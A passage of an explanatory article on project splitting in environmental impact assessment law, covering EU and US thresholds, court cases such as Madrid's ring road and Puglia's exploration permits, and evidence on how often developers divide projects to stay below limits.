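# Project splitting and cumulative assessment in environmental impact law, and their use for AI training thresholds

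## When is an environmental impact assessment required, and why would a developer split a project?

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely effects on the environment. The developer or a public agency carries it out, with public consultation, before an authority decides whether to permit the project. Legal systems that use EIAs generally require them only for projects that could do serious harm. Many set a threshold, such as a number of hectares, kilometres or animals, above which an EIA is required.

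Developers have an incentive to keep a project below a regulatory threshold. Project splitting means dividing one project into parts that go through permitting or assessment separately. It is also called salami slicing, segmentation (in the United States) or piecemealing (in California). The problem has recently spread to AI law, because some AI laws impose duties when a model is trained with more than a given amount of computing power, and a company can train a model in several stages.

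### What an assessment involves and what it costs

The European Union has had common rules on EIA since 1985, and the current ones are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), as amended by Directive 2014/52/EU. An assessment under the Directive has five steps. The developer writes a report that describes the project, its likely significant effects, the measures that would reduce them and the reasonable alternatives it considered. The authority then consults other public bodies and the public, who must have at least 30 days to comment on the report. It examines the report and the comments, and can demand more information. It reaches a reasoned conclusion on the significant effects, and includes that conclusion in its permit decision.

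An authority must take the results of an EIA into account, but the procedure itself does not require it to refuse a harmful project. It may then refuse, giving its main reasons, or consent on conditions that the developer must carry out.

Developers may also want to avoid the publicity that an assessment brings. According to the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a guide to the Directive and its case law, the public must receive the developer's information early in the procedure and, at the end, the decision, its conditions and the main arguments for it. Interested parties can then challenge the decision in court. For a contested project, this probably matters more than the consultants' fees, since opponents get the developer's own account of the likely harm and a formal chance to object. When three consultancies looked for developers to interview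 for the European Commission's *Collection of information and data on the implementation of the revised Environmental Impact Assessment Directive* (2024), some declined because they did not want a study to name and describe their project.

The same consultancies collected what cost figures the member states had. Only 13 of the 30 authorities that replied could estimate the cost to developers, so the numbers are patchy. These four countries gave separate figures for a full assessment and for screening, which is the authority's decision whether a particular project needs an assessment at all:

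| Country | Screening | Full assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | €5,000 | €20,000 |
| Croatia | €4,000 | €35,000 |
| Slovakia | up to €7,000 | up to €20,000 |
| Denmark | €7,000 | €130,000–400,000 |

Assessment usually cost less than 10% of the project total. Denmark, Spain and Italy reported 1% or less, although the Danish figure is based on offshore wind farms, which cost billions. Estonia reported 1% to 15%. Based on these figures, fees are a weak motive for splitting a large project, but they could well matter to a small firm with a small quarry.

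Delay is probably the bigger expense. The consultancies estimated that the whole process takes 20.6 months on average. A 2010 study found an average of 11.3 months, but it used a different questionnaire, so the process may not have slowed by that much. National authorities most often blamed delays on a shortage of staff and expertise, followed by missing or poor documentation.

### The two lists in the European Directive

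Article 2(1) of the Directive requires projects to be assessed before consent if they are likely to have significant effects on the environment because of, among other things, their nature, size or location. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024), a fact sheet by the Court of Justice of the European Union on its case law, explains that this duty applies only to the kinds of project listed in Annex I or Annex II, so a project of any other kind falls outside the Directive even if it is harmful.

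Annex I contains projects with an inherent risk of significant effects, and these always need an assessment, apart from narrow exemptions. Some entries have no size attached: any nuclear power station counts, and so does any motorway. To others the European Parliament and Council attached numbers:

- a quarry or open-cast mine whose site exceeds 25 hectares
- a pig farm with more than 3,000 places for production pigs
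- an overhead power line of 220 kV or more that is longer than 15 km
- a new road of four or more lanes that runs for 10 km or more in a continuous length

Splitting a project only helps a developer avoid a full assessment when the entry has a numerical threshold. Annex I covers motorways of any length, and the European Commission study includes an 8 km section of motorway in Croatia that went through a full assessment. An ordinary four-lane road of the same length would have been below the 10 km threshold.

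Annex II is a longer list of projects that may or may not do significant harm. It includes wind farms, shopping centres and holiday villages, along with quarries, pig farms and power lines too small for Annex I. The authority screens these projects to decide whether they need an assessment. Each member state chooses whether to screen case by case, by its own thresholds, or by a mixture of the two, and it may set a floor below which a project needs neither screening nor assessment. Annex III lists the criteria, which cover the characteristics of the project (such as its size, waste and pollution), the sensitivity of the location, and the type of impact. The authority must decide within 90 days of receiving the developer's information, though it can extend this in exceptional cases, and must publish its main reasons whichever way it decides.

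An Annex II project may still need an assessment. In the countries with comparable data, about 82% of the projects that were assessed were Annex II projects, though this figure doesn't show how often screening leads to an assessment. Much seems to depend on the country. Greece reported an average of 1,317 assessments a year and Germany 272, while Austria had 13 in 2021. The consultancies listed differences in screening practice as one possible explanation.

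Suppose a company wants to quarry 40 hectares. A single project of that size exceeds Annex I's 25-hectare threshold, so the authority must require a full assessment. If the company instead files two applications for 20 hectares each, both fall below the threshold and under Annex II. If the authority then decides at screening that neither needs an assessment, the company can quarry the same 40 hectares without writing a report or going through a consultation on one.

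Based on averages in the Commission's study, splitting the project saves the company about 11 months. The company avoids four steps that together average 14.7 months: scoping (settling what the report must cover), the report, the consultation and the reasoned conclusion. Screening, which it still needs, averages 3.7 months. The estimate is rough because the average for each step comes from a different set of countries. At Croatian prices, the company also pays for two screenings at €4,000 instead of one assessment at €35,000. If national law exempted quarries under, say, 10 hectares from screening, five applications for 8 hectares each would avoid screening too.

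A developer may keep a project under the Annex I threshold to avoid an assessment, but the authority can still require one at the screening stage. In one of the study's cases, a Danish firm wanted to extract sand, gravel and stone from 22 hectares, which is below the threshold, and the authority required an assessment anyway.

A developer can also avoid a mandatory assessment by expanding a project in stages. Under point 24 of Annex I, an extension needs a mandatory assessment only if it meets the threshold "in itself". A Latvian quarry's 88-hectare expansion was well past the threshold. An operator who starts with 20 hectares and later adds 20 more stays in Annex II both times, at least on the wording. Smaller changes go to screening if they may have significant adverse effects, and authorities often have good reason not to require a full assessment. In Wallonia, for example, an authority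 cleared a single turbine inside an existing wind park. However, a developer cannot argue that changes to existing works fall outside the law altogether. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Kraaijeveld* (1996), a case about reinforcing Dutch dykes, because it would let works with significant effects avoid assessment merely for being modifications.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would change some of these rules to speed up environmental assessments. As summarised in the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, authorities would only screen changes and extensions, and would require a full assessment only for major works whose environmental risks match or exceed those of the original project. That would favour an operator who starts with a large project and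 adds smaller pieces, though one who doubles the size of a quarry would presumably still need a full assessment.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026. It lengthens some of the Commission's time limits, according to Eunews' *EU Council makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages* (2026). Parliament adopted its own position on 25 November. It wants screening done in 45 days and the whole procedure in 300, not counting the time a developer needs to write the report, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*. Faster assessments would weaken the motive for splitting. Parliament also wants to exempt some work entirely. The European Environmental Bureau's *Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help* (2026) objects that certain farming, forestry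 and water projects could then go ahead with no assessment. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate a common text, which the campaign group expects in early 2027.

### The American trigger: a federal action with significant effects

The United States has the older law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The Council on Environmental Quality (2022), the White House body that oversees the Act, explains in the preamble to a rule that NEPA requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" and to give the public a chance to take part.

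The Act requires a full environmental impact statement only when there is a federal action, meaning roughly that a federal agency builds, funds or licenses something, and the effects are significant. It has no general table of size thresholds in hectares or kilometres. An agency that is unsure whether the effects are significant first writes a shorter document called an environmental assessment. If it finds no significant effects, it publishes that finding and the process ends. Otherwise it prepares the full statement and releases a draft for public comment. Agencies also keep lists of routine actions, known as categorical exclusions, that normally need neither document. Some of these exclusions have acreage limits, which raise the same problem as Europe's numerical thresholds. The Act requires the agency to consider the consequences of an action but allows it to go ahead in spite of them.

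Splitting a project can keep some or all of it from meeting one of these NEPA conditions. If an agency treats a 60 km highway through a forest as six 10 km projects, it may find each time that the loss of woodland is minor, and nobody writes an impact statement on the total loss. Alternatively, a state could pay for the forest stretch itself and ask for federal funds only for the stretches on either side. The damaging part then involves no federal action, so NEPA does not apply to it. Private builders can do something similar by finishing everything on dry land before they apply for the federal permit to fill a wetland in the middle of the project.

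In Europe, the applicant is usually the one who benefits from splitting a project, but under NEPA the agency may also benefit, because it is responsible for the environmental impact statement and has to defend it in court. Much of NEPA practice changed in 2025, but the statute still requires a statement for major federal actions with significant effects.

### Innocent reasons for building in parts

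A project can be divided for reasons unrelated to assessment. A bank may release money for the second phase only once the first is earning. A housebuilder may wait to see whether the first hundred homes sell before building more. One firm may open a quarry, and another may later decide to put a concrete plant next door. Borders also divide projects. Two of the cases in the European Commission study were the Italian section of a power line to Austria and the Finnish section of a power line to Sweden. Long transport lines commonly go forward in sections, and the study's German case was a 6 km segment of a 200 km railway.

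Splitting is hard to police because the applications of an evasive company and a cautious one can look identical. The effect on the landscape is the same in either case. Requiring one assessment of everything a developer might eventually build would involve guesswork about the later phases, which depend on demand that may never appear. But waiting to assess those phases makes the comparison of alternatives less useful, since building the first half of a road leaves few possible routes for the second.

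### Aggregation and cumulative assessment

The law has two remedies, which people often confuse. Aggregation treats several works as one project and compares their total with the threshold. Cumulative assessment treats each work as a separate project but considers its effects together with those of other projects. The European Parliament and Council put the basis for both in adjoining lines of Annex III, which requires an authority screening a project to consider "the size and design of the whole project" and its "cumulation with other existing and/or approved projects".

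With aggregation, the authority adds the two 20-hectare quarries together, and their combined 40 hectares exceed the 25-hectare threshold in Annex I. An assessment is therefore mandatory, with no screening decision to make. One report has to cover both quarries and the alternatives to the whole scheme, and the authority can refuse the whole scheme.

Under cumulative assessment, the authority screening the second quarry considers whether its dust, lorry traffic and lost groundwater, combined with the first quarry's effects, are likely to be significant, rather than comparing 40 with 25. It requires an assessment of the second quarry only if it thinks they are, and the report must then describe the combined effects. The first quarry keeps its permit either way.

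The order of applications matters because Annex III mentions only existing and approved projects. On a literal reading, the authority has no other project to consider alongside the first application. The same would be true of two applications filed on the same day, since neither project would have been approved yet.

Cumulative assessment reaches further than aggregation in that it covers unrelated projects. An authority needs some ground for treating two works as one project before it can aggregate them, but it can consider their cumulative effects even if one is a quarry owned by a stranger. The burden then falls on the latest developer, who may have to answer for an area that others have already developed heavily. Cumulative assessment also requires an authority that judges effects, so where the legal duty depends only on a number, it can't be applied and only aggregation will help.

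American practice has a similar pair of concepts, connected actions and cumulative effects. Connected actions depend on each other so closely that an agency must review them together. Cumulative effects concern what the review of a single action must cover. The Council on Environmental Quality restored them to its definition of "effects" in 2022, alongside direct and indirect effects, then withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025.

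## How are projects split, and how common is it?

Ghirxi's University of Malta dissertation, *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2023), lists four kinds of splitting that the European Commission identified in 2009. A developer can spread one activity over neighbouring plots, divide it between closely related owners, start below the threshold and extend later, or break a large modification into several small ones. In other cases that reached court, developers separated a plant from its power line, or a border divided a project into two legal parts.

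### Ways of splitting a project

The simplest way to split a project is to cut it into similar pieces that are each small enough to avoid a mandatory assessment. The city of Madrid divided the refurbishment of its urban ring road into 15 sub-projects, each below the size at which an assessment was mandatory, although together they were well above it. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment led to a further assessment. The developer was a city government, so project splitting is not limited to private firms.

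A developer can also split a project over time. In Sannat, on the Maltese island of Gozo, a developer applied in 2020 to build 22 apartments, 15 garages and a pool. The same applicants then applied separately for two large blocks next to the site. Environmental groups objected that these were all parts of one development of 125 flats, close to a protected nature area. Ghirxi also cites an old Dutch rule that exempted wind farms with fewer than ten turbines. An operator could stay below that limit at first, then exceed it through a later extension.

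Splitting by component separates parts of a development that have different functions. In one Spanish case, a regional court found that a wind farm had been split into two projects, one for the turbines and one for the electrical infrastructure. Spanish law lists wind farms and power lines under different headings, which makes such splitting easy, but another regional court held that the separate headings do not justify separate assessments. Some linked works are separate projects, however. According to IEMA's *Case law when two developments constitute a single project*, a note from a British professional body, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a relief road near Grantham and the housing it would help make possible were two projects.

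Splitting by owner relies on companies or people who are separate on paper. In India, hydropower projects below 25 MW are exempt from environmental clearance, the permit that follows EIA. India Water Portal's *1 dam, 2 projects, many fools?*, a campaigner's account, describes a dam in Karnataka with signboards at its gate for two 24.75 MW projects, one by AMR Power and the other by Rithwick Energy. Both companies are subsidiaries of the Greenko Group. The campaigner reports that the projects shared a dam, an intake canal, a powerhouse building and the channel returning water to the river. CSE, an Indian environmental group, also describes them as one 49.5 MW project. The United Nations climate secretariat registered them separately for carbon credits, and UNFCCC's *24 MW Perla Mini Hydel Project, Karnataka, India* is the entry for the AMR project.

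The split may have been consistent with official practice. According to the campaigner, India's renewable energy ministry treated two projects as separate if they had different powerhouses. Staying below 25 MW also brought subsidies, better tariffs and tax rebates, so avoiding an assessment was at most one motive for the split.

Developers can also split a project by having individuals, rather than subsidiaries, file the applications. In Qala, also on Gozo, different people filed four applications for parts of a 165-apartment complex. Newspapers linked all four applications to one developer, whose online advertising presented the complex as a single project. The first three applications received permits.

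A border can also leave part of a project below a threshold. A power line between Austria and Italy ran about 7.4 km in Austria and 41 km in Italy, so the Austrian section fell short of the 15 km threshold in Annex I. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that the authorities had to assess such a line even though it crossed a border.

Finally, a threshold may determine which authority decides, and a developer who expects easier treatment from one authority can size its projects to fall under it. In Spain, the central government authorises power plants larger than 50 MW, and the regions authorise smaller ones. Developers proposed two solar plants in Huéneja, in the province of Granada, with capacities of 43.4 and 49.6 MW and a shared grid connection. On capacity alone, a single 93 MW plant would have gone to the central government. In 2023 the regional authorities merged the two environmental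 applications, and the consultancy that wrote the environmental study revised it to cover both plants (Análisis Territorial y Ambiental, 2023). These facts don't establish why the developers chose those sizes. In a clearer case, about hydraulic works, Spain's Supreme Court ruled out dividing a project along regional or local jurisdictions and assessing the parts one after another.

India has used a similar rule for projects that clear forest. The central government had the final decision on projects larger than 20 hectares until a 2004 reform raised the limit to 40 hectares (Das 2023, *Decentralizing the Development Conservation Trade off*). The share of projects that state governments assessed rose from 48% to 66%. So for roughly a fifth of projects, the choice of limit determined which government decided, though these percentages do not measure how many developers changed their plans to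 stay under the limit.

### The Spanish and Greek studies

In *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, Enríquez de Salamanca (2016) reviewed the literature, legislation, case law and practice, mainly in Spain. He concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept, which is the best-known claim about its frequency. He also argued that governments have concentrated on developers who split projects to avoid an assessment, although developers also split them in other ways and for other reasons.

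Ghirxi reproduces his table of 24 judgments, 5 from the Court of Justice and 19 from Spanish courts. Half concern wind farms, all of them Spanish, and most of the others concern roads, motorways and railways. In later work he distinguished between homogeneous parts, such as successive lengths of a road, and heterogeneous parts that differ in kind, such as a wind farm's turbines and electrical works.

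In the Spanish judgments, the courts often accepted an innocent reason for splitting a project. In a motorway case, the National Court attributed the division to budgets and building priorities. A regional court accepted that the terrain explained why a wind farm was in five parts, each with its own access and power line. The Supreme Court observed that developers sometimes have to divide a project because of its size or cost, and that judges must decide in each case whether the division is fraudulent or legitimate. Judging by the table's short summaries, the Spanish courts objected to the division in about half of the cases and accepted it in about half.

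Some of these developers still had their projects assessed. In another motorway case, every part went through the procedure. But each report then covers only its own stretch of road, and Ghirxi cites Jaeger (2015), who argued that assessing road projects one at a time significantly underestimates their ecological effects.

Enríquez de Salamanca proposed six remedies, several of which address this wider problem:

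- strengthening strategic environmental assessment, which examines plans and programmes before developers apply for individual projects
- involving the authority that approves the project more closely
- writing specific prohibitions on splitting into regulations
- screening projects case by case instead of by thresholds
- making scoping compulsory
- no longer leaving parts of a project out of its assessment

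Case-by-case screening is the most radical of these remedies, since it removes the threshold that developers try to stay below. Ghirxi reproduces a comparison from a textbook by Glasson and Therivel, who describe thresholds as quick and consistent but likely to produce many projects just below them. They describe case-by-case screening as flexible but slow, costly and open to abuse by officials with political or financial interests. Enríquez de Salamanca lists Spain among the countries that use case-by-case screening against splitting, yet he also reports Spanish judgments on splitting. Some of those judgments may predate the practice, but case-by-case screening is probably not enough by itself.

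The 24 leading judgments are limited evidence that splitting is more common than people accept. They show that disputes about it recur across many kinds of project, but they can't provide a rate because they are not a sample of all projects. A split also reaches a court only if somebody notices it and can pay for a challenge. The villagers near the Karnataka dam settled out of court because they could not afford the fees, according to India Water Portal. But counting every lawsuit as a split would exaggerate the problem, because many of the Spanish claims failed.

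*Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) examines court decisions and administrative practice in Greece, along with the case law of the Court of Justice. Its definition of splitting covers projects that a developer divides during the assessment procedure as well as before it. The paper treats splitting as more than a technical question for assessors and proposes criteria that would work as rebuttable presumptions. If a group of applications met the criteria, the authority would presume that they were one project unless the developer showed otherwise. This would help with the problem of proof, since the developer usually holds the evidence about its own plans. Because the paper is a legal analysis, it is better support for the view that authorities need clearer criteria than for any estimate of how often developers split projects.

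### Surveys and screening records

Most member states had recorded cases of splitting when the European Commission surveyed them for its 2009 review. The cases included pig farms and wind farms in Romania, holiday villages and ski lifts in Bulgaria, a terminal for petroleum products in Estonia, and roads and other infrastructure in several countries, including Poland, Latvia and Cyprus. The survey shows that splitting was geographically widespread but not how often it happened, since a country with one case would count the same as a country with a hundred.

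Malta had no known cases of project splitting in 2009, but Ghirxi later found seven. Six were residential or mixed developments and one was a road junction. Most of the allegations came from newspapers, residents and environmental groups. By 2023 the planning tribunal had decided two of the appeals and ordered an assessment in neither. The increase may be due as much to closer scrutiny as to changes in developers' behaviour.

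The most informative figures come from Denmark, where Nielsen and colleagues (2005, summarised by Ghirxi) examined 98 screenings and interviewed developers and consultants. About 45% of the projects, mainly livestock farms, had changed before or during screening. Some developers had reduced the project's size, while others had changed its location or technology. The researchers regarded this as a success, because the prospect of an assessment had led developers to prevent pollution.

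Bidstrup (2017), who surveyed 121 practitioners, took a less favourable view of informal negotiation before or during screening. He concluded that it was common and that it made the system less effective when the aim was to save the cost of an assessment. He accepted that it could also improve projects if the participants wanted to reduce the harm.

The Danish figures are good evidence that developers change their plans in response to screening, but weaker evidence that they split projects. Moving 300 pigs to a separate application doesn't reduce pollution the way giving them up does. The 45% also includes farms that only changed location or equipment, so the share that shrank must be lower.

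### Do projects cluster just below thresholds?

If developers respond to a threshold, unusually many projects should fall just below it and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they estimate a smooth distribution of project sizes without the threshold and compare it with the actual number of projects just below the threshold.

*Estimating firms' responses to securities regulation* provides an example from a different field, using company filings from 1993 to 2015. Many American securities rules apply only to companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $75 million. The paper found no detectable bunching just below that threshold before Congress added the demanding Sarbanes-Oxley requirements in 2002, and a statistically significant but modest amount afterwards, mostly between 2003 and 2009. This change helps rule out the explanation that companies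 simply tend to be that size.

For environmental assessment, the published numbers are thin. None of the evidence above compares a full set of projects with a smooth distribution. What exists is a handful of documented cases with suggestive sizes:

| Projects | Size of each | Threshold | Combined size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hydropower projects, Karnataka | 24.75 MW each | 25 MW | 49.5 MW |
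| Two solar plants, Granada | 43.4 and 49.6 MW | 50 MW | 93 MW |
| Three solar plants, Huesca | 32.74, 32.74 and 22.92 MW | 50 MW | 88.4 MW |
| Gravel and sand quarries, Haryana | up to 4.5 ha | 5 ha | not stated |

These cases attracted attention, so we can't tell from them how typical such sizes are. The Indian thresholds determine whether a project needs clearance, whereas the Spanish one determines who authorises the plant, and falling below it doesn't remove the need for an assessment. The Huesca plants are from BOE's *Resolución de 8 de enero de 2026* (2026), in which the Spanish environment ministry assessed all three as one project.

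In India, mining leases of less than 5 hectares needed no environmental clearance, and in June 2011 the state of Haryana offered quarries in one district in blocks of no more than 4.5 hectares. In *Deepak Kumar v. State of Haryana* (2012), the Supreme Court asked an expert committee whether anyone had broken up a homogeneous area to get below the limit. The committee's report did not answer the question, but it described mining in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. An extract on the United Nations legal portal InforMEA names four lots that Uttar Pradesh let miners work without clearance because each was under 5 hectares.

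Haryana replied that it kept its blocks at least 1 km apart. The judges considered this insufficient because many small quarries may together do significant harm, however far apart they are. According to InforMEA's summary, they required clearance for leases under 5 hectares as well. The court could therefore deal with the harm without establishing that anyone had split a project. If there was a split, the state made it when it drew up the blocks for auction.

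Even a proper bunching study would not show how common splitting is. Suppose an authority receives four applications for pig farms with 2,900 places, just below the Annex I threshold of 3,000. One farmer always wanted 2,900. Another wanted 3,200 and cut back to avoid an assessment. A company that wanted 5,800 filed the other two. The study's smooth distribution would account for farmers who happen to want 2,900 places, but the method cannot distinguish the farmer who cut back from the company that split its project. Bunching can also result from other rules that use the same limit, such as the subsidies for Indian hydropower below 25 MW.

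A search for bunching can also miss real splits. A company that divides a 40-hectare quarry into four parts of 10 hectares adds nothing to the group just below 25 hectares. The Huesca plants would not appear just below the Spanish limit either, since the largest is some 17 MW under it. To measure splitting, researchers would have to link applications by owner, location, date and shared equipment, then count the linked groups whose combined size exceeds the threshold. To distinguish deliberate splits from ordinary building in stages, they would still need evidence about the developers' plans.

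## When do separate applications count as one project in Europe?

The Directive defines a project as construction works, other installations or schemes, or other interventions in the natural surroundings and landscape. An authority can use that definition to decide whether something is a project, but not where one project ends and the next begins. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has partly addressed this by ruling that splitting a project must not defeat the Directive's purpose. The rule applies whatever the developer's motives, so an authority doesn't have to prove them. The CJEU has mostly left it to national authorities and courts to decide whether particular applications form one project.

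### Ireland's size-only thresholds

The rule goes back to the CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), an infringement action in which the European Commission claimed that Ireland had broken EU law. Ireland had set thresholds of 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forestry and 100 for land reclamation. A project below its threshold needed no assessment, however fragile the site.

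The Commission had examples of what this allowed. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time the question came up in 1996, the workings covered more than 50. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey counted 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares in total, an average of little more than 4 hectares each, against a threshold of 100. Bulldozers had levelled the limestone pavement and destroyed holy wells and ancient field systems. Ireland did not deny that no peat project in the country had ever been assessed.

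Ireland replied that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. It argued that the Directive allowed thresholds and that a theoretical possibility of abuse could not make them unlawful. It also defended the 50-hectare figure as separating commercial extraction from farmers' traditional turf cutting for their own needs. Ireland said that if very small areas of bog needed assessments, the cost would be so high compared with the return that all cutting would stop.

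The Court rejected the demand for proof of abuse. The fault lay in the wording of the Irish legislation, so the Commission could challenge it without waiting for harm. The Court added that waiting would make even less sense under a Directive meant to prevent damage at source.

It then found two faults in the thresholds for peat, forestry and land reclamation. First, they did not depend on a project's nature or location, even though a small project can do serious harm in the wrong place. Planting trees on active blanket bog, for instance, destroys the bog. Ireland could have dealt with this by setting several thresholds for different kinds of project or land. Second, Ireland had left developers able to avoid the thresholds by splitting their projects.

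Ireland had a partial safeguard against splitting. For forestry, the 70-hectare threshold counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The CJEU found this insufficient because different developers could still plant next to each other, each staying below 70 hectares, without any assessment. Those developers aren't splitting a project in the ordinary sense, since they never had a common one. The Court nonetheless dealt with splitting and cumulative effects together, and it has mostly continued to do so. This makes the rule broad, but it leaves unclear whether an authority must add projects together or only consider their combined effects.

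The Commission lost on one point. It had complained that sheep farming was degrading 60,000 hectares of semi-natural land in the west of Ireland, but it failed to show that sheep farming as practised there was a "project". The rule against splitting applies only to projects, however large the combined effect of other activities.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026), the Commission accepts that Ireland amended its law to implement the 1999 judgment. But in June 2026 the Commission announced that it would take Ireland back to the CJEU, because significant peat-cutting was continuing without planning permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. It also complained that nobody was enforcing the rules locally. The Court has not yet ruled, but the referral suggests that a state can remove a faulty threshold from its legislation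 without much change in how peat is cut.

### A section of railway and a power line across a border

The Irish case concerned legislation in general, but *Commission v Spain*, which the Court of Justice decided on 16 September 2004, concerned specific railway works. Spain was laying a second track along 13.2 km of railway between Las Palmas and Oropesa and adapting the line for speeds of up to 220 km/h. The railway would follow a new route around Benicasim for 7.64 km. Annex I then covered the construction of lines for long-distance railway traffic, with no minimum length. Spain had not carried out an assessment.

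Spain argued that a line between two towns only 13.2 km apart was not long-distance. The Court answered that the section was part of a 251 km line between Valencia and Tarragona. If Spain were right, authorities could cut any long line into short sections and avoid applying the Directive to the whole line or any of its sections.

The Court also rejected Spain's other arguments. Spain said it was improving an existing line, not building a new one, but the Court held that a second track can produce a lot of noise and have lasting effects on wildlife, soil and landscape. Spain also pointed to a 1992 assessment of Benicasim's development plan, but that plan covered only the bypass around the town, so at best it dealt with part of the project. Spain had held a public inquiry on a viaduct of about 750 metres, but it published the information only after work on the project had started.

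The CJEU's *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009) raised the same problem with a numerical threshold. An Italian company, Alpe Adria Energia, wanted to build a power line between Austria and Italy. The government of Carinthia, an Austrian province, counted only the Austrian section, because Austrian law had no rule for including the part abroad, and decided that no assessment was necessary. It also argued that the Directive's provisions on cross-border effects apply only to a project that lies wholly in one country and affects another. The province's environment ombudsman challenged the decision, and Austria's environment tribunal referred the question to the CJEU.

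The CJEU started from the full length of 48.4 km, which is above the 15 km threshold. A project of that size is still covered by the Directive even though the Directive has no express provision on lines that cross a border. The Court reasoned, by analogy with the Spanish railway case, that the Directive would lose much of its effect if an authority could leave out the part of a project that lies in another country.

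In both cases the Court considered the whole line when classifying the section, but it did not require a single assessment of the whole line. The Commission had confirmed that its action against Spain concerned only the 13.2 km section, and the Court found that Spain should have assessed that section. Austria had to assess the project on its own territory. Counting the full length against a threshold ensures that each section gets an assessment, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone compares alternatives for the entire route. Jaeger's objection that road-by-road assessment underestimates ecological harm would apply equally to a railway that Spain lawfully assessed in twenty separate sections.

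### The Madrid ring road and the question of intent

The CJEU's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) is the closest of the five cases to ordinary project splitting. It concerned 15 sub-projects on Madrid's M-30 ring road. Regional rules required an assessment for works on more than 5 km of existing road, and only one sub-project exceeded that length. An environmental group challenged the approvals, and a Madrid court asked the CJEU whether the Directive applied.

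The city's main defence was that the Directive's annexes mention motorways, express roads and roads, but not urban roads. The Court replied that a motorway or express road can run through a city. The city also said that it was refurbishing a road, not building one. The Court held that refurbishment can count as construction if its size and manner make it equivalent, which matters for a scheme that put long stretches of road underground. The city also could not avoid an assessment by arguing that the scheme would benefit the environment. It said that it wanted to reduce congestion and accidents, but some estimates put the increase in traffic at nearly 25%, and an assessment would normally be how to find out who was right.

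The Court then repeated the rule against splitting and told the Madrid court to check whether the sub-projects belonged together "by virtue, in particular, of their geographical proximity, their similarities and their interactions". The words "in particular" show that the list is not complete. The Court did not rank the three features or say how much of each is enough. It hardly needed to here, since the city had given the whole scheme a single name, "Madrid calle 30", and all the works were on or around the same road.

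Madrid also told the national court that it had never intended to avoid the Directive, and that every Spanish authority that had reviewed the projects read the law the same way. The CJEU recorded this claim among the arguments but did not address it again. An outsider can observe the projects' proximity, similarity and interaction without evidence of the city's motives.

The other judgments also suggest that the rule applies even when nobody meant to evade assessment, though some are better evidence than others. In the Irish case the Commission did not have to prove misuse, and in the Spanish railway case the Court of Justice called the authorities' good faith irrelevant. But both were infringement actions, which concern whether a state met its obligations rather than why it failed, so good faith would have been no defence anyway. Madrid and Carinthia are stronger evidence because they concerned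 the treatment of particular projects. In Carinthia the Court applied the rule even though nobody had split anything and the company had simply applied for a power line that crossed a border.

This is in tension with the approach of Spain's Supreme Court, which has asked judges to decide whether a division is fraudulent or legitimate. An innocent explanation, such as a budget that pays for one stretch of motorway at a time, may show that nobody meant to evade the law. But under the CJEU's approach it does not show that the stretches are separate projects, and it does not reduce their combined effects.

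The court victory in Luxembourg did little for the residents of Madrid. *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, a short report by Transport & Environment, observed that the road was almost complete by the time of the ruling.

### Four exploration permits off Puglia

On 27 August 2013 an Australian oil and gas company, Global Petroleum, applied for four exploration permits in adjoining areas off the coast of Puglia, in southern Italy. Italian law capped the area of an exploration permit at 750 km². Each area was slightly smaller than that, but together they covered almost 3,000 km². The region of Puglia argued that the company had divided a single exploration project to avoid the cap, and that the cap should apply to each operator rather than each permit.

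Size, timing, ownership and location do not seem to be enough to make separate applications a single project. In *Regione Puglia* (2022), a company planned to search for oil and gas with air guns, which send seismic waves into the seabed and may harm marine life. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent Italy from granting the company several adjoining permits. Italy had to ensure that the combined area still allowed the best possible exploration, technically and economically, and that the permits respected the aims of the EU's Hydrocarbons Directive, above all fair access for competing companies. It also had to assess the projects' cumulative effect.

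Puglia had asked for something close to aggregation and got cumulative assessment. If the 750 km² cap had applied to the operator, Global Petroleum could not have had all four areas. Under cumulative assessment, it can have them as long as the authorities consider the effects of the four surveys together and find them acceptable.

There are two reasons to doubt that the judgment is a retreat from the Madrid ruling. First, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had asked only about the Hydrocarbons Directive, and the CJEU brought in the EIA Directive on its own initiative to give a full answer. It never had to decide whether the four surveys were one project. Second, the split had not kept the surveys from being assessed. The company had requested an environmental assessment for each of them, and the ministries had found all four compatible with the environment.

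The cap also served a different purpose from the thresholds in the other cases. A limit on permit size mainly stops one company from reserving more seabed than it can use well, although the Court noted that the Italian procedure was partly there to protect the environment. Italian law evidently expected companies to hold several permits, because it set a separate ceiling of 10,000 km² on the total area one corporate group could hold. Stangl found the outcome unsurprising in *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, because the Directive gives member states wide discretion. Whether splitting defeats a threshold seems to depend on what the threshold is for. Four permits of 750 km² may be compatible with competition between oil companies and still produce more noise in total than local whales can tolerate, which is why the Court added the duty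 to assess them together.

### The English test and the Wingfield factors

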